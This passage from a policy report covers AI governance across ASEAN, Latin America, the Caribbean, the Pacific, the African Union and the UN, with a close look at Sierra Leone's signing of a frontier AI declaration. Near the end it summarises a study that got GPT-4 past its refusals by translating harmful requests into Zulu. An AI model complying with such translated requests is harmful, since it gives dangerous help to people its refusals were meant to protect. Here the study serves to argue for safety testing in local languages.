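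The opposite claim, that the guide helped bring about legislation, is harder to support. It gave officials a shared vocabulary of risk and some practice in applying it, which both help in drafting a statute. But Vietnam had its own industrial reasons to legislate and foreign models to copy. The guide probably had little effect on whether governments passed laws, and more on the internal policies of companies that had no law to follow.

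ASEAN could still move towards binding rules through the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a treaty its members have been negotiating since 2023. The negotiations cover AI, but the treaty's obligations would mainly concern trade and digital services.

### Santiago, Montevideo and the bills that came first

Latin American governments have no regional organisation with the EU's powers, and they cooperate on AI through ministerial meetings. Chile hosted one in October 2023, which produced the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics, and Uruguay hosted the next in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. Colombia held a separate ministerial meeting in Cartagena in August 2024, which produced its own declaration. The three texts from these meetings are political commitments.

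The Santiago signatories based their text on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and adopted all ten of its principles. According to Okolo and Raji, the signatories stressed human rights, inequality, indigenous knowledge and cultural heritage, and recognised that governments should reduce AI's risks. They did not sort those risks into levels, as the EU and ASEAN do, or into types, as the African Union does, so their text gives regulators no guidance on which systems to inspect first.

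The national bills look quite different:

- **Brazil's** has two regulated levels, excessive and high risk. It requires an assessment before a system goes on sale and provides for penalties.
- **Chile's** first bill has four levels, from unacceptable to none, and covers systems used in Chile even if the developer is abroad.
- **Mexico's**, from April 2024, has three levels and requires official approval before anyone deploys a system. Developers would also need consent from the owners of protected works used in training.

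The risk levels in the Brazilian and Chilean bills cannot have come from the Santiago Declaration, which has none. Legislators also introduced both bills in the spring of 2023, months before the Santiago meeting, and Peru had already enacted a short AI law by then, in July. The EU AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, is the likelier model.

Scholars call this spread of European rules the Brussels effect. Okolo and Raji report that critics worry rules designed for Europe may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and capacity to enforce them. This worry seems well founded for Mexico's plan to approve systems in advance. Germany had not finished appointing its authorities ten months after a legal deadline, so a regulator with fewer staff could easily end up with a backlog of systems awaiting a decision.

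The declarations did lead governments to meet regularly. The Santiago governments set up a working group under Chile and proposed an intergovernmental council on AI to build up the region's capabilities and bring national policies closer together. Okolo and Raji expect small countries to gain most from such cooperation, because they can pool resources and avoid repeating each other's work. These gains depend on the council having staff and a budget, which a non-binding declaration does not oblige any government to provide.

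### Very small states in the Caribbean and the Pacific

Caribbean governments were invited to the Latin American meetings, but their problems differ in scale. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people, less than a tenth of Malta's population. A country that small may have one official for all digital policy.

UNESCO's Caribbean office and the Broadcasting Commission of Jamaica published a Caribbean AI Policy Roadmap in 2021, three years before the African Union's strategy. It advises governments on subjects such as governance, skills and preserving Caribbean culture. Governments can use the advice without endorsing anything, and no regional body checks whether they do. Jamaica appointed a national AI task force in 2023, but with close to three million people it is large by Caribbean standards.

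The smallest states may be better served by sharing AI expertise than by each writing a national strategy. Five Eastern Caribbean countries already share a telecommunications authority, ECTEL, which they created by treaty in 2000. It gives them specialist advice that none could easily afford alone, while each country keeps a national commission to issue licences. They could divide work on AI in the same way. For example, a shared team could examine a hospital's diagnostic software, and each government could then decide whether to buy it. The team would need a treaty or contract and a steady budget, neither of which a policy roadmap provides.

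Pacific island countries are at an earlier stage and have mostly treated AI as part of wider digital policy. Their ministers signed the Lagatoi Declaration on digital transformation in 2023, and an action plan for 2024 to 2030 followed. Okolo and Raji found no stand-alone regional AI framework. In its 2025 digital strategy, Fiji promised a national AI framework by 2027, and in April 2025 Papua New Guinea was completing a framework for AI adoption. Distance, weak infrastructure and dependence on tourism explain why these countries have put reliable internet access ahead of AI regulation.

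### The regions compared

| Framework | Obligation on governments | Money | Monitoring | National uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Coordinated Plan | Request | About €1 billion a year for research from 2021; national shares undefined | Annual reviews planned but not carried out | 10 of 28 had strategies by the 2019 deadline, 23 of 27 by mid-2023 |
| EU AI Act | Law | Members fund their own authorities | Public list of contact points; the Commission can take members to court | 9 of 27 had named both types of authority by June 2026 |
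| African Union strategy | Request | No budget; a regional fund is planned | Governments evaluate themselves; review due in 2027 | 16 of 55 had strategies by spring 2025, on one count |
| ASEAN guide | Voluntary | No fund of its own | No duty to report | Vietnam has a law, Singapore mostly voluntary tools; Cambodia was drafting a strategy in 2025 |
| Santiago and Montevideo declarations | Political commitment | No common fund | Working group and ministerial meetings | At least six countries have strategies or policies, some older than the declarations |
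| Caribbean roadmap | Advice | Each government finds its own | None | Jamaica has had a task force since 2023 |

The African Union is more fairly compared with the EU of 2019 than with the EU of 2026, beside which it looks weak. In 2019 the EU, too, was only asking its members to adopt national AI strategies. Six months after the EU's Coordinated Plan, 36% of its members had one. About nine months after the African Union adopted its own strategy, 29% of its members did. Both percentages include national strategies older than the regional text, and people who count African strategies disagree on what qualifies. Still, the gap is small considering how much richer the European governments were.

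Four and a half years after the EU's plan, 23 of its 27 member states had national AI strategies. The African Union will be four and a half years from its own starting point in January 2029. It would be unreasonable to expect the same result by then, because European strategies came with money that few African treasuries have. France announced €1.5 billion for its first strategy and Germany announced €3 billion, and neither budget came from the EU.

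The African Union could adopt some EU practices at almost no cost. For example, the European Commission publishes a list of all 27 members, with a dash beside each one that has no AI contact point. The list did not prompt many governments to act, since the number of members with a contact point rose only from seven to eight between September 2025 and March 2026. But it gave journalists and researchers an official record to check. Outsiders have had to count for themselves how many African countries have an AI strategy, and in 2025 they reached different totals, 13 and 16.

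## The influence of small and developing states

Most governments have had no part in the best-known international agreements on AI. For its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven of these agreements, all from outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them, and that only the G7 members belonged to all seven.

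These numbers depend partly on which agreements the advisory body chose. One was a G7 ministers' statement, which no other country could have joined, and the body left out regional texts such as the ASEAN guide. But the sample also included the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, whose hosts could have invited any country.

### Participation in 2026

The New Delhi Declaration lists 89 countries, by Global Government Forum's count, so 104 of the UN's 193 members are not on it. The Call had 20 countries at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland, and the Paris Declaration had nine a day after the meeting. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both of these autumn texts, so 24 countries signed at least one.

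Of the UN's 193 members, 169 have signed neither of the two texts on frontier AI, and 24 have signed at least one. If all 24 also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, 104 members are on none of the three lists. That number falls to 85 if only the five G7 members among the 24 endorsed it. The true figure is probably near 104, since governments that sign demanding texts tend to sign loose ones too. That is fewer than the advisory body's 118, but most of the improvement comes from the New Delhi Declaration, in which governments promised least.

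Poverty is a bigger obstacle to signing than small size. Ten of the Call's 20 countries and four of the Paris Declaration's nine have fewer than ten million people, the usual threshold for a small state at the UN. But Sierra Leone is the only country on either list that the World Bank classifies as low-income. Of Africa's 54 UN members, only Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, and only Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration.

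A country's name on a declaration shows that its government accepted the text, but not that it influenced the wording. Better evidence of influence would be a seat in the drafting group, or a new passage in a later draft that matches what the government had asked for. Sierra Leone probably had little influence on the wording of the Paris Declaration, because the text barely changed between the first published version and the later one that added the country's name. Sierra Leone's president may still have argued for changes during the talks.

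### The case against signing

A sceptical finance minister in a country with no frontier developer could argue against signing a frontier AI declaration like this:

1. The main duties fall on developers and on the governments that can regulate them.
2. A state without a developer can neither carry out those duties nor make anyone else do so.
3. If the others keep their promises, every country benefits, whether it signed or not.
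4. A signature gives the state no control over whether they keep them.
5. The state therefore gains nothing by signing.

The first two premises are mostly right. Exceptions include whistleblower channels and tests in local languages, but a government can open a channel or run a test without signing anything.

The minister's case depends on the third premise, which is only half true. If OpenAI builds a reliable way to shut down a dangerous model, it protects Liberia, which has not signed, as much as Sierra Leone, which has. The same goes for the shared repository of evaluation tools promised in Paris, because the signatories want it to be publicly accessible. But a government can share warnings about incidents with some countries and not others, and it will presumably think first of the countries it already works with.

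The fourth premise is true for now, but the signatories left most of the details open, including what counts as a serious incident, which format evaluators should use, and whether there will be a cooperation mechanism at all. Signatories will probably be asked for their views on these first. The minister is right that signing doesn't guarantee a benefit, but it may bring some chance of one with very little downside.

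### Possible gains

Anyone will be able to read the non-sensitive evaluation findings that the Paris signatories promised to publish. A signatory may have an advantage in learning about the sensitive ones, because it can ask a British or Japanese institute for a briefing and cite their shared commitment to technical cooperation, though the institute can still refuse.

Early warning of AI incidents is potentially the most valuable gain for a country with few security specialists of its own, but the alert system does not exist yet. Suppose a developer discovers that criminals can trick its model into revealing customers' passwords, and a bank in Freetown uses that model. A warning on the first day would let the bank switch the model off, but if the bank learns of the problem from newspapers a month later, it may already have lost its customers' money.

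If Britain takes AI standards to the G20 in 2027 as planned, the African Union will need a position on them. A member government that has already signed a text on frontier AI safety will have a better claim to help write that position.

**Standing with donors.** Signing may make a government look like a serious partner to donors that fund digital projects. This is the weakest of the four reasons for signing, because no donor has publicly tied funds to an AI declaration. The World Bank was funding Sierra Leone's digital programme almost four years before the country signed in Paris, so the signature cannot explain that funding.

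### Possible losses

The main burden of AI diplomacy on a small foreign ministry is staff time. In 2026 governments met in New Delhi in February, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and in Shanghai from 17 July. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, two days after the launch of the Call, and the Paris meeting followed in November. An official who prepared thoroughly for all of these would have had little time left to work on a national AI strategy.

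Signatories also risk accepting rules that other countries wrote for their own problems. The common framework promised in Paris concentrates on dangers that could reach Sierra Leone, such as cyberattacks, rather than on local ones, such as a health chatbot that gives wrong answers in Krio. The Stimson Center argues that global governance is critical for Africa but not sufficient, because people experience AI's harms locally. It also puts Africa's share of the world's data centres at 2%, which gives African governments very little leverage over how companies run them.

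Wording that developing countries want can also alienate the United States, whose cooperation they most need. The United States reportedly disliked the February 2025 Paris Statement's emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Developing countries could drop that language to keep the United States involved, or retain it and reach agreement mostly with countries that have few frontier AI developers.

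Small and developing states also face pressure to choose between the great powers. China competes openly for developing countries' support. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from the July meeting in Shanghai and republished by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, calls for urgent action so that the Global South can benefit equally from AI. It favours open-source development and training for developing countries. It also asks leading AI companies to build guardrails into their models and calls for AI to remain under human control, so its aims overlap with those of the Call.

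So far governments have not had to choose between the two camps, because signing one side's declaration does not rule out signing the other's. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, for example, attended the Shanghai conference in July and signed the Nordic Call in September. Signing with both would become harder if one side offered computing power only to countries that adopted its technical standards, or if a ministry had to pick one country's cloud service for its public records.

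### Sierra Leone's signature

President Julius Maada Bio of Sierra Leone has called for stronger global cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice in global governance, according to his office's *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*. The Paris Declaration partly meets the first request but does almost nothing about the second, because it does not mention Africa and creates no body in which an African government would have a seat.

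These two requests probably explain why Bio signed, because both continue Sierra Leone's existing diplomacy. The country sat on the UN Security Council in 2024 and 2025, and its president coordinates the African Union's campaign for permanent African seats there. In April 2024 it hosted a West African conference on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Bio said the aim was to develop a common approach, allAfrica reported, and presented the conference as a response to the UN Secretary-General's appeal for negotiations to finish by 2026. The governments attending called for a binding treaty. Sierra Leone had therefore treated AI as a question of international security more than two years before the Paris meeting.

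Bio's regional role may also have helped. He addressed the African Union–European Union summit in Luanda as chair of the ECOWAS heads of state (Bio, 2025, *Statement on Governance, Peace, Security, and Multilateralism*). If France, as host, wanted at least one African signature, it had good reason to approach a leader with that experience, though this is a guess about its motives.

The plans and staff behind Sierra Leone's signature are at a much earlier stage. In May 2026 the Ministry of Communication, Technology and Innovation was still developing the country's first national AI strategy with the World Bank. It was holding three days of discussions on a draft report about the country's readiness for AI with journalists, civil society, companies and other public bodies. Unless the ministry finished the strategy very quickly after that, Sierra Leone signed a declaration on frontier AI before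 it had any national AI plan.

MoCTI's *Sierra Leone Takes a Purpose-Driven Approach to AI* describes the assessment as covering compute, capacity and context, meaning infrastructure, skills, and policy and regulation. UNESCO had been running similar assessments with dozens of governments, so the ministry's claim that this one is among the first of its kind in the world is hard to accept. In The Calabash Newspaper's *Government and World Bank Join Forces to Advance AI Strategy*, the minister, Salima Bah, said the purpose was to find out "which national challenges AI can help us solve today". That is a sensible question for a poor country, but it is about development. Any work on testing or incidents would have to fall under policy and regulation.

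Sierra Leone has limited funding and telecommunications access. According to Premier Media's *Sierra Leone Advances National AI Strategy to Support Digital Expansion* (2026), the country received a $50 million World Bank grant in January 2023 for its digital transformation project, of which AI is only one part. The government says it has invested more than $400 million in telecommunications, but official figures suggest that about 60% of the population does not use telecommunications services, so most people have never been able to use a chatbot and could not report a harmful one. They could still be affected by AI if a ministry used it to decide who receives a benefit.

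Three smaller projects could help Sierra Leone keep its Paris promises:

- **Data.** The country prepared its first national data strategy in 2025 because, as MoCTI's *Sierra Leone’s First National Data Strategy Officially Launched* (2025) admits, public institutions had fragmented systems and incomplete records. A hospital cannot tell how often an AI tool misses an illness if it has no reliable record of who was ill.
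- **Training.** MoCTI ran leadership training on cyber security and AI with Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, and Sierra Leone's National Cybersecurity Coordination Centre. The centre would be a natural place to receive the incident warnings discussed in Paris.
- **Languages.** In November 2025 the ministry signed a partnership with Nigeria's information technology agency, the company Awarri and the Christex Foundation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria and Sierra Leone signed Artificial Intelligence Research, Talent Development*. It covers research, training and the adaptation of models to local needs. Anyone who can adapt a model to Krio can also test one in Krio.

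With a modest budget, these projects could supply most of what Sierra Leone needs to fulfil the promises within its reach, although none began as a response to the Paris Declaration or focuses mainly on frontier AI. The whistleblower channel might need even less, since the country's Anti-Corruption Commission already takes confidential reports from the public and could accept reports about AI too.

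### How small states gain influence

Sierra Leone joined a text that others had written. A small state can have more influence by writing one itself, as Norway and Finland, each with fewer than six million people, did with the Call. Their leaders chose its three requests and decided whom to approach first. They also added a sentence about access to expertise for countries in all regions, which larger powers might have left out. Seven weeks later, the Paris signatories cited the Call in their own text.

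Not every small state could copy this. Norway and Finland are rich and have experienced diplomats and direct access to the German chancellor. If the presidents of Sierra Leone and Liberia had published the same 250-word text on the same day, they would probably have gathered fewer signatures and much less attention.

Small states can also gain influence with relatively few resources by helping governments share policy experience. In 1992 Singapore founded the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the UN that now has more than 100 members. Singapore and Rwanda used the group's digital branch to prepare an AI Playbook for Small States, which they launched at the UN in September 2024. The playbook, which no country has to endorse, collects members' experience of writing and implementing AI policies so that governments with few digital officials can see what similar countries have tried.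 Singapore and Rwanda gained influence over what other governments regard as normal practice and became obvious countries to consult. It is unknown whether any country has changed its policy because of the playbook.

Small states have a vote equal to that of the United States at the UN General Assembly, which they lack at a summit. The Group of 77, a negotiating group of developing countries, has 134 members, enough for a two-thirds majority if they all vote the same way. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. The United States objected that the UN was overreaching, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against the appointments.

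Many of America's European allies also voted in favour, so the vote was not purely a victory for developing countries. The result also shows how little a majority can force on a powerful state, because the Assembly can appoint experts and ask for a report but cannot make an American company give those experts access to a model.

A country can also act through a regional organisation. The African Union Commission endorsed the Paris Statement, which cites the Union's continental strategy, a document that also belongs to African states that had never attended an AI summit. But a regional position is usually a compromise. Kenya may want joint testing of frontier models, while a neighbour with unreliable electricity may want the Commission to focus on asking for data centres.

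### The UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel

The UN is the only one of these forums in which every small state has a seat by right. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both promised in the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica, with about five million people, led the negotiations together with Spain. That role is much clearer evidence of influence over a text than signing a finished declaration.

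Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments met with civil society, academics, companies and technical experts. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire* (Spiniello, 2026) describes the purpose as broadening a discussion in which countries with less AI capacity had had limited influence, even though it directly affects them.

Developing states gained several things from the way the Dialogue and the panel are set up. They can all attend the Dialogue without a host's invitation. One of the panel's two chairs must come from a developing country. No more than two of its 40 members may share a nationality, so the United States and China together can supply at most four. The panel's annual report to the Dialogue on AI's opportunities, risks and effects gives small ministries a scientific summary from a body their own governments helped create.

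Small and developing states did not gain any power over AI developers. The panel's reports may not prescribe policies, and the Dialogue produces a summary by its chairs, not a negotiated agreement with duties. Both bodies cover only non-military uses of AI, so Sierra Leone has to pursue its concern about autonomous weapons elsewhere. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, but the Dialogue cannot require anyone to pay into it.

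The meeting did give African groups an audience. *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the six countries' framework was announced alongside the Dialogue on its first day. Niyel, an advocacy organisation, led the initiative. It is encouraging that such a group could bring six countries together, but this also raises the usual question of whether the framework represents the governments' views or the organisation's. It will be fair to call the framework the governments' own if they put it into their laws or budgets.

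In its submission to the Dialogue, the Global Center on AI Governance warned that African countries could become a dumping ground for used AI hardware, and that frontier models contain too little African language and culture. It borrowed the African Union's four risk categories but sorted the risks differently, placing bias and privacy among the structural risks, whereas the Union puts them at system level. Even so, the Union's labels had reached a UN process, which is the kind of influence Spiniello concentrates on.

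### Can the African Union influence global rules?

In her book *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes three centres of digital power. The United States relies on private companies, China combines state direction with industrial capacity, and the European Union relies largely on regulation. Spiniello accepts that this explains why decisions in Washington, Beijing and Brussels matter elsewhere, but objects that it makes everyone else look like recipients of other people's rules, platforms or infrastructure.

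Spiniello's alternative starts before there are rules to export, when governments are still deciding which problems deserve attention and what to call them. A regional organisation can settle its members' priorities at that stage and coordinate their positions before international negotiations end. Spiniello's main example is the African Union's AI strategy, read together with the Union's convention on data protection, its data policy framework and the African declaration on freedom of expression. On this view, African influence comes from a body of texts that support one another, and does not depend on proving, through a single strategy, that Africa is a "fourth digital empire".

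A search for African laws that other continents have copied would miss most of what the African Union does, but its influence over priorities is hard to demonstrate. Many governments at the UN talk about inclusion and capacity-building, and they would have done so without an African strategy. Convincing evidence would be an unusual phrase or proposal that appeared first in an African text, then in an African negotiating position, and finally in a UN agreement.

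The timing also makes it less likely that the strategy influenced the Global Digital Compact. The Union's Executive Council endorsed the strategy about a week after UN negotiators received a third revision of the Compact. African diplomats could have used earlier drafts of the strategy, but its formal approval came very late for a text meant to set the agenda. The Union has a better opportunity with the UN Dialogue, which meets again in 2027, and with the British plan for the G20.

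Spiniello acknowledges that participation may be formally broad while a few countries and companies still control infrastructure, agendas and concepts. European rules spread because foreign firms want to sell to Europeans, and American and Chinese influence comes through cloud services, loans and equipment. The African Union has no comparable leverage over AI developers. It could gain some if its members bought AI services together and agreed on the conditions, since a company that can afford to lose one small ministry as a customer may not want to lose 20. A shared purchasing rule would increase African influence more than another statement of principles, but governments would have to give up some control over their own contracts.

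### Safety tests for African conditions

African researchers could also influence global rules by finding the dangers that Ireri and colleagues argue Western safety tests miss. Those tests assume conditions such as reliable electricity, working emergency services and backup systems, which are often missing in many African countries.

Ireri and colleagues call a harm "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP. The second threshold depends on the size of the economy. A loss of $400 million would meet it in an economy of $8 billion, but in the United States the same loss would be roughly a thousandth of 1% of GDP, and an evaluator there might reasonably give it little attention.

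They then break a risk down into a hazard, the people or systems exposed to it, and how vulnerable those are. Suppose a model can help criminals attack a mobile payment service. The hazard is the same in Norway and Kenya, but far more Kenyans depend on mobile money for wages, food and medicine, and fewer have a bank card to fall back on. An evaluator who measured only the model's hacking skill would rate the risk the same in both countries.

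Two further conditions keep the definition from covering every problem involving AI. The model must be necessary to magnify an existing danger, and the harm must arrive too suddenly for people and governments to cope as they normally would. Gradual job losses would therefore fall outside the definition, however serious they became.

To find such risks, the researchers suggest looking at how often similar disasters have happened, questioning experts systematically, working through scenarios, and tracing how a failure in one part of a system could spread to others. A country can begin all four without a large computer. For testing, they recommend open tools and a tiered approach, in which checks that need few resources come first and only the worrying cases go on to more demanding ones. This would suit a country like Sierra Leone, which could run the first tier and ask a better-equipped institute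 for help with the second.

The case is weaker for loss of control. Ireri and colleagues conclude that African conditions are unlikely to produce their own kinds of misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Unfamiliar languages and settings are more likely to expose faults that the model has everywhere. This limits the argument for a separate African science of AI safety but strengthens the argument for including African testers in shared safety research, because developers in California would also want to know about those faults.

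Their paper argues for such tests but does not report results from them. Some evidence comes from an older paper, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 53% of the requests in Zulu and to fewer than 1% in English. Developers have had three years to fix this weakness, and current models may do much better. But the researchers found it using a public translation service and ordinary access to the model, which a university in Freetown could also afford.

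Zulu has millions of speakers and a written literature, so it is far from the hardest case. The other Paris signatories are unlikely to test frontier models in Krio, Mende or Temne themselves.
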